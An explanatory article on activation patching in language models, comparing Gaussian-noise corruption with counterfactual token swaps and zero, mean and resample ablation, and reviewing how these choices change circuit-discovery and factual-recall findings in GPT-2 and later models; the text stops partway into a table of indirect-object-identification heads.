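# Noise-based and counterfactual-prompt corruption in circuit discovery

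## Activation patching and the ways to corrupt a model

Activation patching is a method for finding out which parts of a neural network produce a particular behaviour. A researcher runs the network on an input, replaces one of its internal values (an activation) with a value from elsewhere, lets the rest of the computation continue as usual, and measures how much the output changes. If it changes a lot, that part of the network probably matters for the behaviour. The method is used in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer trained networks into algorithms a person can follow. Much of the work on language models uses it for circuit discovery, the search for the few parts of a model that carry out one narrow task. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) lists causal tracing, interchange intervention, resample ablation and causal mediation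 analysis as other names for the method. Some authors use one of these names only for a particular variant, which makes the literature harder to read.

Choosing a replacement value for an activation is difficult because no value simply turns it off. Researchers have overwritten activations with zeros, with averages, and with activations from a run on a counterfactual prompt, which is similar to the original but has a different answer. Others have added random noise to the input and then tested which activations repair the damage when restored. Each method assumes something about what the rest of the network would have received if the part in question had not done its job, and the methods do not always identify the same parts. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, complained that papers tended to corrupt prompts and score the results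 in their own ways, so earlier findings might depend heavily on the method used. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, later compared seven earlier studies on six points of method and found that no two agreed on all six.

### What there is to patch

The networks in question are transformers, the architecture of GPT-2 (a family of OpenAI models from 2019 that serves as the test bed for much of this research) and of nearly all large language models since. A transformer takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token by a vector, the token's embedding. That vector is the opening value of the residual stream, a running total to which every layer adds something. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, think of the stream as a communication channel: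 it does no processing itself, and the layers communicate by adding to it and reading from it. With h(l) for the stream at one token after layer l, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, write the update at each layer as

h(l) = h(l − 1) + a(l) + m(l)

where a(l) is the contribution of the layer's attention heads and m(l) that of its MLP.

An attention head moves information between tokens. For each token, it computes weights over that token and the ones before it, mixes information from those positions according to the weights, and adds the result to the stream at the current token. The heads in a layer work independently, so their outputs add up. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) is a small two-layer network that works on each token separately. GPT-2 small, the GPT-2 model used most often in this research, has 12 layers with 12 heads and one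 MLP each, for a total of 144 heads. After the last layer, the model converts the stream at the final token into a score, called a logit, for every item in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities for the next token.

The residual stream is a sum, so a researcher can overwrite an attention head's output by subtracting the vector the head added and adding a different one. Every later component then computes from the altered sum as usual.

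A model's computation can be pictured as a graph. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien et al., 2022) defines the nodes as terms of the computation, such as heads and MLPs, and the edges as the connections by which one node's output enters another's input. A circuit is a subgraph responsible for some behaviour. The paper's own example, indirect object identification (IOI), has become the standard one. The task is to complete "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", and the paper attributes most of GPT-2 small's performance on it to 26 attention heads. Components many layers later can still read what an early head adds to the residual stream, so *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker et al., 2023) also counts connections between distant layers. At that level of detail, GPT-2 small has about 32,000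 edges.

A researcher can overwrite a node or an edge. Overwriting a node changes the input to all later components, while overwriting an edge changes the summed input to only one. Miller and colleagues observe that replacing a node affects many causal pathways at once and can have unintended side effects, while narrower interventions are harder to implement and require more computation.

Researchers usually test a proposed circuit by ablating every component outside it, which means replacing each component's output to remove its contribution. They then check how closely the remaining circuit reproduces the full model's output, a property called faithfulness. The circuit has no output to check until they choose what replaces the rest of the model, so the choice of replacement value affects both the search for a circuit and the test of it.

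### Three runs on "The Eiffel Tower is in"

The standard activation patching procedure runs the model three times. In Zhang and Nanda's example, the clean prompt is "The Eiffel Tower is in", with the answer "Paris", and the corrupted prompt is "The Colosseum is in", with the answer "Rome".

1. In the clean run, the model processes the clean prompt and the researcher saves the activations of all the components of interest.
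2. In the corrupted run, the model processes the corrupted prompt and the researcher records its output. The probability of "Paris" should now be low.
3. In the patched run, the model processes the corrupted prompt again, except that the researcher overwrites one component's activation with the value saved from the clean run. The model computes everything after that point afresh.

If the model answers "Paris" again in the third run, the restored activation carried enough information about the Eiffel Tower to recover that answer, even though the prompt is still about the Colosseum. Restoring a single component usually moves the output only part of the way back toward "Paris". The researcher repeats the third run for each component in turn, 144 times to cover the attention heads of GPT-2 small, and gets a map showing which components matter most.

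Meng and colleagues popularized this procedure for studying factual knowledge, and they corrupted the subject of the sentence with random noise rather than replacing it with another landmark. They collected 1,000 factual statements that GPT-2 XL (the 1.5-billion-parameter member of the family) completes correctly. The model gave the right next token an average probability of 27.0%, and noise on the subject reduced this to 8.47%. They call the gap between the clean and corrupted runs the total effect. A state's indirect effect is the part of that gap recovered by restoring that state alone to its clean value. The map plots these indirect effects.

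When a corruption barely changes the model's output, the total effect is close to zero, so patching any component can restore little and provides little information about the circuit.

### Five corruptions

Two of the common methods act on the input, and three act on a component inside the model. In the formulas, x is the clean prompt, x′ is a counterfactual prompt, A is a component, and A(x) is its output on x. M(x; A ← v) is the model's output on x when the researcher sets A's output to v.

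**Gaussian noise corruption (GN)** adds random noise to the embeddings of the key tokens, for example those of "The Eiffel Tower":

e(i) ← e(i) + ε(i), with ε(i) drawn from N(0, (3σ)²), for each key token i

Here e(i) is the embedding of token i and σ is the standard deviation of token embeddings over a body of text. The factor 3 comes from Meng and colleagues, who repeated each run with ten different draws of noise. They found that noise at one standard deviation produced a very small total effect. Weak noise can have little effect because the original embedding is still present and the model can sometimes use it. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that a noise level only slightly below the original level may let the model recover the correct completion.

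**Symmetric token replacement (STR)** swaps the key tokens for similar ones and so produces a counterfactual prompt:

x′ = x with t(i) ← t′(i) for each key token i

where t(i) is the original token and t′(i) its substitute. The substitute must have the same length in tokens, because the patched run copies an activation from a position in one prompt to the same position in the other. "The Colosseum" for "The Eiffel Tower" is the textbook pair.

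**Zero ablation** replaces a component's output with a vector of zeros:

M(x; A ← 0)

**Mean ablation** replaces it with the average of the component's outputs over a reference set of n prompts z:

M(x; A ← (1/n) Σ A(z))

**Resample ablation** replaces it with the component's output on another prompt, usually a counterfactual one:

M(x; A ← A(x′))

Terminology for the last of these varies. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) uses "resample" only when the other prompt is drawn independently at random from the task, and calls the version with a matched partner prompt "counterfactual ablation". It also proposes optimal ablation, in which the replacement is the constant that minimises the ablated model's expected loss.

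Whether a method corrupts the input or a component determines which activations can change. GN and STR change the prompt, which affects every activation that depends on the key tokens. When the researcher then restores one head, the heads around it are still corrupted, and the restored head's effect on the output depends on them. Zero, mean and resample ablation start from a clean run and can change only the ablated component and the activations after it. The counterfactual prompt x′ that STR produces is also a natural source of values for resample ablation.

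A researcher can apply noise or zeros to any sentence without tailoring them to the task. A counterfactual prompt takes design work, and some behaviours may have no good partner sentence. Li and Janson count this against the method, since the design is subjective and differs from task to task. Zhang and Nanda argue in favour of STR that it gives the model ordinary text. In their experiments, the corrupted prompts come from the same distribution as the clean ones, so they induce activations that the model normally produces. Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise pushes the model off-distribution, into states unlike those it enters on ordinary text. They would use noise only where tokens do not align or no analogous token exists.

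Wang and colleagues object to zero ablation for a different reason: zero is an arbitrary value. If a head's output stays near some non-zero average, later components may rely on that average as a constant offset. Setting the output to zero removes the offset along with whatever the head was computing for that prompt. They report that zero ablation gave noisy results in practice and that this may be why.

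### Restoring clean activations or inserting corrupted ones

The Eiffel Tower example patches a clean activation into a corrupted run, while other studies patch a corrupted activation into a clean run. Heimersheim and Nanda call the first denoising and the second noising (a term that covers any corruption, Gaussian or not). They stress that the two are not symmetric, since denoising shows which activations are sufficient to restore the behaviour and noising shows which are necessary for it.

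They illustrate this with a logic gate. Suppose component C produces the right answer only when A and B both give it correct input. In a corrupted run, restoring A or B alone doesn't recover the answer because the other is still wrong, so denoising finds only C. In a clean run, corrupting any of the three breaks the answer, so noising finds them all. If C needs correct input from only one of A and B, denoising finds all three and noising finds only C.

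Of the seven studies that Miller and colleagues tabulate, three restore clean activations and four insert corrupted ones. This choice of direction is linked to the type of corruption, because Gaussian noise came into use together with restoration, while zero and mean ablation inherently damage a clean run. A published noise-based map and a published mean-ablation map of the same behaviour therefore differ in both direction and corruption, so a disagreement between them cannot be attributed to the corruption alone. Experiments that hold the direction fixed and change only the corruption are much more useful for isolating the corruption's effect.

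### Scoring the change

The size of an effect also depends on how the researcher measures the output. Let r be the right answer ("Paris") and r′ the answer to the counterfactual prompt ("Rome"). Zhang and Nanda compare three measures, all in the restoring direction.

*Probability.* The effect is P(r) in the patched run minus P(r) in the corrupted run.

*Normalised logit difference.* The logit difference is LD = Logit(r) − Logit(r′), and the effect is

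[LD(patched) − LD(corrupted)] / [LD(clean) − LD(corrupted)]

A value of 0 means the patch had no effect, and 1 means it fully restored the clean result. Values outside this range are possible but unusual.

*Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence.* This measures how far one probability distribution lies from another. For the clean distribution P and some other distribution Q over the next token t,

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(t) log [P(t) / Q(t)]

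and the effect is KL(clean ‖ corrupted) − KL(clean ‖ patched), in other words how much closer the patch brings the output to the clean one.

Probability is the easiest of the three metrics to understand and probably the worst for finding components. It responds exponentially to logits. Heimersheim and Nanda note that adding 2 to a logit may raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on its starting value. Probability also cannot fall below zero. Some components make the right answer less likely, and restoring one of them in a corrupted run should lower P(r). If the corruption has already brought P(r) close to zero, it can barely fall further, so the component goes undetected. Zhang and Nanda demonstrate this failure on the IOI task.

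The logit difference suits a transformer's structure better than probability does, because each component adds to the residual stream and the logits are close to a linear function of the stream. It also cancels any effect that is equal for both answers. In the IOI task, a head that raises the logits of all names equally makes "Mary" more probable without helping the model choose between Mary and John, so it leaves the logit difference unchanged. Wang and colleagues found that over 100,000 IOI sentences, GPT-2 small preferred the right name to the wrong one 99.3% of the time, with a mean logit difference of 3.56, yet the mean probability of the right name was only 49%. Most of the model's uncertainty was about something other than which of the two names to pick.

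The logit difference (LD) can also mislead, though. Suppose LD is +3 in the clean run and −3 in the corrupted one. A patch that wrecks the output, so that all tokens have equal logits, gives LD = 0, and the formula returns 3/6 = 0.5. Half of the performance seems to have been restored, but the model has only stopped giving "Rome" the higher logit. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore recommend checking the individual logits too, although they still trust the logit difference most.

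KL divergence doesn't require a second answer and covers the whole output distribution. This makes it suitable for general-purpose search, and Conmy and colleagues use it in ACDC, their algorithm for removing unimportant edges one by one. However, it also includes shifts between words unrelated to the task.

The logit difference is slightly harder to use with noise, because adding noise to "Eiffel Tower" doesn't produce a definite wrong answer. Zhang and Nanda took the wrong answer, r′, from the matching counterfactual prompt, so that both corruptions were measured the same way.

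### A constructed example with two heads

The following example is constructed: the numbers come from no real model. It has two heads, A and B, and one output, the logit difference D between a right and a wrong answer:

D = g(b)(a + 3), with g(b) = min(1, b/4)

Head A writes the number a to the residual stream, and head B writes b. A carries the information about the prompt, writing a = 2 on the clean prompt and a = −2 on the counterfactual one. B writes b = 4 on both, and its output controls the strength of A's signal. The signal passes at full strength when b is 4 or above, and below that it shrinks in proportion to b, reaching zero at b = 0.

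On the clean prompt, D = 1 × (2 + 3) = 5. On the counterfactual prompt, D = 1 × (−2 + 3) = 1, so the model still leans towards the first answer, but much less.

We now ablate each head in the clean run. For mean ablation, the reference set contains the two prompts in equal parts, so the average is 0 for A and 4 for B. The effect is the fall in D from its clean value of 5.

| Replacement | A set to | D | Effect of ablating A | B set to | D | Effect of ablating B |
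|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resample | −2 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 0 |
| Mean | 0 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 0 |
| Zero | 0 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

Zero ablation ranks B first, ahead of A. Resample and mean ablation miss B however low the threshold is set, because they measure its effect as exactly zero. They also give different sizes for A's effect, because mean ablation uses the average of 2 and −2, which removes the signal for the right answer, while resample ablation uses −2, which reverses it. For the same model and prompt pair, a researcher who kept only heads with an effect above 3 would report A under resample ablation, nothing under mean ablation, and B under zero ablation.

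The disagreement also affects the test of faithfulness. A circuit that consists of A alone gives D = 5 when B is resampled, which reproduces the full model perfectly, but D = 0 when B is set to zero.

Next, we corrupt the input and restore the heads one at a time. The counterfactual prompt gives (a, b) = (−2, 4). Noise on the embeddings disturbs both heads. To keep the arithmetic short, we use only two noise draws, which give (1, 1) and (−3, 5).

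| Corruption | D when corrupted | D with A restored | Gain | D with B restored | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual prompt | 1 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Noise, first draw | 1 | 1.25 | 0.25 | 4 | 3 |
| Noise, second draw | 0 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Noise, average | 0.5 | 3.125 | 2.625 | 2 | 1.5 |

Corruption with the counterfactual prompt assigns all the credit to A, while noise assigns 2.625 to A and 1.5 to B, or 0.58 and 0.33 on the normalised scale. B gets a share because the first draw reduced the volume to a quarter, which neither prompt does. Restoring A hardly helps in that draw because the restored signal still has to pass through a damaged B. As noted earlier, a restored head has to work among corrupted neighbours. The results also differ greatly between draws (B matters twelve times as much as A in the first and not at all in the second), so they need to be averaged over several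 draws.

The direction of patching also matters here. Inserting the same noised values into the clean run lowers D by an average of 3 for A and 1.875 for B. The two heads rank in the same order as before, but the effect sizes differ. With the counterfactual prompt, direction makes no difference because only one head changes between the two runs, so it has no other changed head to interact with.

The shape of g guarantees the disagreement in this example, so the example shows only that such disagreements can happen. How often real heads behave like B is an empirical question. But the mechanism is general. Resample and mean ablation keep whatever is constant across the prompts and remove what varies, so they replace B's constant output with the same value. Zeros and noise disturb both constant and varying information.

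### Constant and varying information

Whether missing B is a mistake depends on the question. If the question is which heads make the model prefer one answer on one prompt and a different answer on the other, B plays no part and the first two rows of the ablation table are right. If the question is which heads the behaviour needs to occur at all, B is indispensable, and a method that misses it gives an incomplete answer. Zero ablation does detect B, but it does so by setting B's output to zero, a value B never produces. The effect of 5 may therefore partly reflect later components working badly on a value they never normally receive. This disruption is severe in the example, where setting one head to zero silences the other. It seems reasonable to mention B in a full account of the mechanism, but a ranking that puts it above A is still misleading about where the information comes from.

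Most circuit work deliberately excludes information that is the same in both prompts. A language model completing a sentence about the Eiffel Tower also represents that the text is English, that the sentence states a fact and that a place name should follow. Researchers looking for the part that handles the landmark want to leave this other processing undisturbed. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example prompts "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". Patching between them finds components that treat Merkel and Biden differently. It doesn't find components that detect a political leader or make the answer a country, because these do the same thing on both prompts.

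Researchers control what mean ablation preserves by choosing which prompts to average over, since information that is constant across those prompts remains in the average. For the IOI task, Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences with the same grammar but three unrelated names, so that no name repeats and there is no single plausible indirect object. Averaging over the IOI sentences themselves, the obvious choice, would have kept the information that the task depends on, because every IOI sentence repeats one of its two names. They also computed a separate average for each sentence template. The word at a given position may be a verb in one template and a noun in another, so averaging across templates would have blurred grammatical information that they wanted to preserve.

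Counterfactual prompts raise the same issue more sharply, because the choice of swap determines everything the experiment can find. Heimersheim and Nanda list several possible counterfactuals for an IOI sentence of the pattern "John and Mary … John". Using new names in the same pattern ("Alice and Bob … Alice") reveals where the model represents the names themselves. Changing the last name to "Mary" reveals where it represents which person is the indirect object. Changing it to "Alice" removes the repetition, and so reveals the components that detect a repeated name. The first swap would miss those components, for the same reason that B is missed in the constructed example. B would also become visible if another counterfactual prompt made it write 1 instead of 4. Resample ablation would then give D = 0.25 × 5 = 1.25, an effect of 3.75, nearly as large as A's.

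Noise does not let researchers choose which information to corrupt. Adding it to the embeddings of the key tokens may corrupt anything that later components read from those tokens, including the identity of the landmark and the fact that it is a landmark. A component that shows up under noise but not under a counterfactual prompt may therefore handle information that the original and counterfactual prompts share. Or it may matter only because noise has put neighbouring components into a state they never otherwise enter. The size of the effect alone does not distinguish these two explanations.

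## MLP layers in factual recall and arithmetic, under noise and swapped tokens

Gaussian noise came into activation patching through research on factual recall. Using only noise to corrupt prompts, Meng and colleagues concluded that recall takes place in MLPs at early-to-middle layers, while the model processes the last token of the subject's name. When Zhang and Nanda repeated the experiment with one subject swapped for another, most of the peak at those layers disappeared. On arithmetic, however, they found that swapping numbers gave a sharper peak than adding noise.

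### Causal tracing with noise on the subject

Meng and colleagues call their version of the three-run procedure causal tracing. Each prompt names a subject and a relation, such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", and GPT-2 XL has to supply the object, "Seattle". To collect facts the model could recall, they let it continue a prompt and kept the text only if the correct object appeared before any other capitalised word. They then added noise to the subject's tokens, which lowered the probability of the correct object by 18.6 percentage points on average. With the noise in place, they restored the clean state at each token and layer in turn.

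Restoring the residual stream had a large effect at the end of the prompt in the upper layers, which is unsurprising because the model computes its prediction from that position. It also had a large effect at the last subject token in the middle layers, where restoring a single state at layer 15 of 48 (counting from 0) recovered 8.7 points on average, nearly half the gap.

A residual stream state contains the output of all earlier layers, so this result doesn't show which components were responsible. The researchers therefore restored MLP and attention outputs separately. At the last subject token, MLPs recovered up to 6.6 points and attention only 1.6, while attention mattered more at the end of the prompt. Restoring any one MLP's output generally had a negligible effect, so they restored ten consecutive layers at a time. The 6.6 points came from restoring layers 13 to 22, a window centred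 on layer 17 that covers about a fifth of the network.

Another experiment tested whether the clean states needed the MLPs to have their effect. The researchers inserted a clean state at the subject token as before, but froze the MLPs at that token to their outputs from the corrupted run. Clean states in the lowest layers then lost their effect, while those in higher layers mostly kept it. Freezing attention instead produced no such pattern. This suggests that a clean subject name has little effect until the middle MLPs have processed it, and that they have finished by the higher layers. Meng and colleagues hypothesised that each middle MLP receives an encoding of the subject and outputs memorised properties of it, which attention later copies to the end of the prompt. This test supports their hypothesis better than the peak alone does, but the frozen outputs came from a run with noise, so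 any objection to noise applies here too.

The last subject token is typically the decisive one in averages over 1,000 facts, but individual facts can differ. For "Windows Media Player", the decisive token was "Windows", and for the place where Madame de Montesson died, it was mainly "Madame". *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) applies causal tracing to 100 sentences with one-token subjects. The effects stayed in the early MLPs in GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-3.2-1B, but the token right after the subject gained importance in every model tested. The paper suggests that a longer name gives the model several positions over which to accumulate knowledge about the subject.

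Meng and colleagues tested whether their results were robust. Extending the noise to the token after the subject reduced the effects somewhat but left the pattern in place. They also tried noise with the same mean and covariance as real token embeddings, and uniform noise between −3σ and 3σ. Both gave smaller effects that were still large enough to trace. They found a similar early site in GPT-2 medium, GPT-2 large, and EleutherAI's GPT-J (6 billion parameters) and GPT-NeoX (20 billion). These checks are useful, but they vary only the noise or the model, and none of them replaces the subject in the prompt with another real one.

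### The same model with swapped subjects

To swap subjects, Zhang and Nanda built PairedFacts, a dataset of 145 pairs of prompts taken from Meng and colleagues' data. The prompts in a pair have the same number of tokens but different answers. For example, "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of" (baseball) is paired with "Don Shula professionally plays the sport of" (football). Each prompt served once as the clean prompt and once as the corrupted one. GPT-2 XL gave the right token an average probability of 49.0% on this set, compared with 27.0% on the original 1,000 facts, so the paired prompts were easier for the model.

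Zhang and Nanda restored MLP outputs at the last subject token, five adjacent layers at a time. With noise, the effect peaked clearly around layer 16, as in the original study. With swapped subjects, that peak was "not salient at all", whether they measured probability or logit difference. Across window sizes, the peak was 2 to 5 times as high with noise as with swapped subjects. The first three layers also showed large effects, but they set these aside because the first MLP in GPT-2 strongly influences the output on any task. In GPT-2 large, with windows of three and five layers, noise again concentrated the effect more strongly in early-to-middle MLPs.

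Part of the gap in probability may come from the strong rival answer that swapping subjects introduces. The average clean logit difference on these pairs was 6.85. Each prompt played both roles, so the average under swapped subjects must be −6.85. If a patch recovers a fifth of the distance between the two, or 2.74, the logit difference rises to −4.11, and the right answer is still about 60 times less probable than its rival. The patch has barely changed the right answer's probability, even though it recovered a fair amount of the logit difference. Noise introduces no such rival, so a similar recovery can produce a visible gain in probability.

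This can't be the whole explanation, because the peak also faded in the normalised logit difference. In a simple additive model, a group of MLPs contributes +c to the logit difference on the clean prompt, −c on the swapped-subject prompt and 0 under noise, while the whole network contributes +T, −T and 0. Restoring the group recovers 2c out of 2T with swapped subjects and c out of T with noise, so the normalised effect is c/T both times. A gap of 2 to 5 times must therefore come from something this model leaves out, such as interactions between components or noise that damages some contributions more than others.

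The MLPs may handle information that Wagner and Shula share, or the MLPs' clean outputs may partly repair an unusual state that the noise created. Results on PairedFacts don't distinguish between these explanations. Zhang and Nanda do not claim that the results from noise are illusory or overly inflated.

The choice of metric also affects the other half of the original claim, about which token matters. When Zhang and Nanda patched MLPs at every position in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, the last subject token stood out more when they measured effects by probability, as Meng and colleagues had, than by logit difference.

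### Restoring several layers at once

Both studies used sliding-window patching, which restores several adjacent MLP layers together. For example, the researcher restores layers 14 to 18, records the effect at layer 16, then moves the window up by one layer and repeats. A peak at layer 16 therefore measures the effect of restoring all five layers, not layer 16 alone.

Zhang and Nanda compared restoring a window of neighbouring MLP layers together with restoring each layer separately and adding up the effects. The window's peak was typically at least 20% higher than the sum's, across window sizes, metrics and corruptions, whereas the two would be equal if the layers acted independently. With noise corruption and probability as the metric, the original settings, the gap was significant for windows of three, five and ten layers. The single-layer peak at layer 15 was fairly weak, and none of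 the single-layer plots for GPT-2 XL had a strong peak in the middle layers under either corruption.

They suggest two reasons. When a researcher restores only layer 15, the MLP at layer 16 still computes from a partly corrupted residual stream and adds a corrupted output. Restoring a window overwrites those outputs too, so corrupted information doesn't spread inside it. The layers may also jointly perform a step that no single layer achieves, such as a large boost to the right answer.

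Measuring in probability further inflates the apparent effect of restoring a window of layers together. Suppose the corrupted probability is 8.47%, as in the original study, and each of five layers adds exactly 0.2 to the logit of the right answer, with nothing else changing. Restoring one layer raises the probability to 10.2%, a gain of 1.7 points, and five such gains sum to 8.4 points. Restoring all five together adds 1.0 to the logit and raises the probability to 20.1%, a gain of 11.6 points. This is 38% more than the sum, even though the layers don't interact. But Zhang and Nanda saw the excess with logit difference too, so the softmax can't account for all of it.

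Restoring a window of layers can still be legitimate. If a model spreads the recall of a fact over ten layers, restoring one of them should have little effect, and Meng and colleagues concluded from their weak single-layer results that recall is spread out in this way. But a window can also make a broad, weak pattern look like a sharp one. Zhang and Nanda recommend trying single layers first, and using windows only where single layers have small effects.

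### Arithmetic in GPT-J

Zhang and Nanda's experiment on arithmetic is evidence that noise does not always exaggerate peaks. They gave GPT-J two solved problems followed by a third to complete, and kept only the prompts it answered correctly. The numbers ranged from 1 to 250 for addition and subtraction and from 1 to 23 for multiplication. In one condition they added noise to the embeddings of the two numbers in the last problem, and in the other, STR, they replaced those numbers with random ones from the same range. Then they restored one MLP layer at a time at the last token of the prompt.

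For addition and subtraction, swapping the numbers gave a concentration up to four times sharper than adding noise did. For multiplication, the two corruptions gave nearly the same concentration. Zhang and Nanda describe the sensitivity to corruption as "rather unpredictable" and don't explain why the result reverses from factual recall. The two experiments differ in task, model, token position and number of layers in each patch, so we can't tell which of these caused the reversal.

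They also tried a metric that Stolfo and colleagues had devised in 2023 for this kind of task. With r for the right answer and r′ for the answer to the other sum, it is

½ × { [P(r, patched) − P(r, corrupted)] / P(r, corrupted) + [P(r′, corrupted) − P(r′, patched)] / P(r′, patched) }

This metric had an extremely pronounced peak under swapped numbers, mostly because of the first denominator. A model given a different sum assigns almost no probability to the original answer, so the formula divides by a tiny number. Under noise, the original answer usually keeps some probability, so the metric is inflated much less.

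Suppose that restoring one layer raises P(r) by 0.02 and restoring another raises it by 0.01. If the corrupted probability is 0.1, the first term of the metric is 0.2 for one layer and 0.1 for the other. If the corrupted probability is 0.0005, the terms are 40 and 20. One layer still has twice the effect of the other, but the difference between them has grown from 0.1 to 20. Averaging these ratios over many prompts also gives most of the weight to the prompts with the smallest denominators. Peak heights in this metric are therefore not comparable between corruptions. The fourfold difference reported above doesn't depend on this metric, since it was measured with probability and logit difference.

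### How much noise is enough

Unlike swapping tokens, adding noise requires choosing its size. Heimersheim and Nanda cite Zhang and Nanda for their warning about slightly weaker noise, but the cited paper doesn't seem to contain this finding. Zhang and Nanda set the noise at three standard deviations, following the original study, and report no comparison of levels. Nanda is an author of both papers, so the remark may come from his unpublished experience. The nearest published test is by Meng and colleagues, who used one standard deviation. That is a third of the usual level, so their test supports the general worry about weak noise but gives little evidence about levels just below three.

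A rough calculation suggests why the level matters. Assume that the coordinates of an embedding vary around zero with standard deviation σ, and add independent noise of standard deviation kσ. In a high-dimensional space, the cosine similarity between the original and the noised embedding is then about

1 / √(1 + k²)

This is 0.71 for k = 1, 0.45 for k = 2 and 0.32 for k = 3. In the 1,600 dimensions of GPT-2 XL, two unrelated random vectors usually have a similarity within 0.05 of zero. So even at the standard level of k = 3, a clear trace of the original token remains in the input, though it takes experiments to find out whether the model can use it. Three is not a special value in this formula. Stronger noise would hide the token better, but would also move the input further from anything the model was trained on.

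The safest approach is probably to report how well the model performs in the corrupted run, which shows directly how much damage the noise did. The raw size of the noise is not comparable across models, so Meng and colleagues matched it to the scale of each model's embeddings, using 0.025 for GPT-J and 0.03 for GPT-NeoX.

### When noise is the practical choice

Noise is still practical despite these drawbacks. It needs no partner prompt, so a researcher can apply it to a large set of existing sentences without rewriting them. If the metric is probability or KL divergence, the researcher also doesn't need to choose a wrong answer to compare with the correct one.

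There is also a scientific argument for using noise. As the example of Merkel and Biden showed, a swap can't reveal components that treat both subjects alike, and this limit applies to the test of causal tracing. Meng and colleagues hypothesized that middle MLPs recall properties of the subject. Being a sportsman is one such property, and PairedFacts holds it constant for Wagner and Shula. The flat curve under swapped subjects is therefore good evidence about what distinguishes one athlete's sport from another's, but weaker evidence about the recall of properties in general. Swapping Wagner for a mountain would change the shared property too, but it would produce a nonsensical sentence about the sport a mountain plays and lose much of the advantage of using ordinary text.

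### Noise-based tracing in 2025 and 2026

Several recent papers on factual recall and knowledge editing use noise-based patching, usually at the original noise level of three standard deviations. Heimersheim and Nanda wrote in 2024 that the method "has not been used much recently", which may have been true then but no longer holds in these two areas.

Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Stochastic Chameleons*, used causal tracing with noise to study how an irrelevant sentence in the prompt alters a model's answer. After a sentence about the Honda Civic, for example, Llama-3 gave Japanese instead of French as the original language of a film. They added noise either to the irrelevant sentence's subject and object or to the question's subject, and measured which states restored which answer. Information from the irrelevant sentence reached the last token from layer 17 onward, while the model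 integrated information about the question's subject from layer 8. Noise is well suited to separating the two because the researcher can choose which part of a prompt to corrupt. *PRISM Edit* (2026) similarly extends causal tracing to facts that change over time, separating the subject's contribution from the date's.

Other work has applied the method to new kinds of models and inputs. *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models* (2026) applies it to mixture-of-experts models, which route each token through only some of their MLPs. It measures the logit difference between the true answer and a chosen false one, which is a better metric but requires choosing a false answer, something noise alone doesn't require. *Do Factual Recall Mechanisms Carry over from Text to Speech* (2026) compares written and spoken prompts in SpiritLM, a model that handles both. In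 audio, it isn't obvious which tokens contain the subject, and using noise doesn't solve that problem.

Outside factual recall, *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) studies how an analyst's presentation in the prompt influences a model's numerical estimate. Its metric divides the recovered change by the total change due to noise. Some of those totals were close to zero, so the researchers capped extreme values at the 5th and 95th percentiles. The arithmetic metric has the same problem with small denominators, though in this paper it arises under noise.

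*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Park and Jo, 2026) is the most thorough of these replications. Masked diffusion models fill in hidden tokens using the text on both sides, so they could have recalled facts in a different place from GPT-2. Park and Jo traced two of them, LLaDA and Dream, and two ordinary language models of matching size, LLaMA-3 and Qwen2.5. All four had an early site at the last subject token, mainly in early-to-middle MLPs. The peaks in the diffusion models were weaker and more diffuse, even when Park and Jo compared facts that the models predicted with similar confidence.

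The levels of noise look more uniform than they are:

| Work | Tokens with noise | Noise level | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meng and colleagues | Subject | 3 × the standard deviation of token embeddings over a body of text | Probability |
| Cheng and colleagues | Parts of the irrelevant sentence, or the question's subject | 0.3, given as 3 × the standard deviation of input embeddings | Log probability |
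| *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models* | Subject | 3 × the standard deviation of the embedding matrix | Logit difference |
| *Trust, but Don't Verify* | Analyst's presentation | 3 × the empirical standard deviation of embeddings | Expected first digit of the estimate |
| Park and Jo | Subject | 3 × the standard deviation of subject-token embeddings, for each model | Share of the lost probability recovered |

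The standard deviation of an embedding matrix counts every vocabulary item once, however rare, while the standard deviation over a text counts common tokens many times, so three standard deviations may differ between the two. Cheng and colleagues also give a single value, 0.3, for three families of models. It would equal three standard deviations in all of them only if their embeddings had the same scale.

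Repeating the noise experiment on newer models shows that the early site isn't specific to GPT-2, but it can't settle the disagreement over swapped subjects because it uses the same corruption. Park and Jo's additional checks, disabling MLPs directly and estimating importance from gradients, are more informative. Both supported the early-to-middle site at the last subject token, which makes it less likely that noise created the site, but they don't establish how tall the peak should be.

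They changed facts at different layers and measured how well each edit worked. The best range overlapped with the traced site but didn't match it exactly, in line with an earlier finding by Hase and colleagues, so they used these measurements rather than the peak to choose which layers to edit.

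## Attention heads found under noise and swapped tokens in three tasks

Factual recall has no agreed list of components that a good method should find. Zhang and Nanda also compared noise with swapped tokens on three tasks for which other researchers had already published a circuit: indirect object identification (IOI), predicting a year later than a given one, and completing Python documentation. They again restored clean activations in a corrupted run, but searched for attention heads instead of MLPs. The heads they found depended on the type of corruption, the metric and which token they corrupted.

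### The heads of the IOI circuit

In the standard IOI sentence, the subject John appears twice and the indirect object Mary appears once. A simple way to solve the task is to list the names, remove the one that appears twice and output the other. Wang and colleagues argue that GPT-2 small does roughly this, using 26 heads in seven classes. In the usual notation, 9.6 is head 6 in layer 9, with both numbers counted from 0.

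| Class | Heads | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | At the second "John", attend to the first and signal a repetition |
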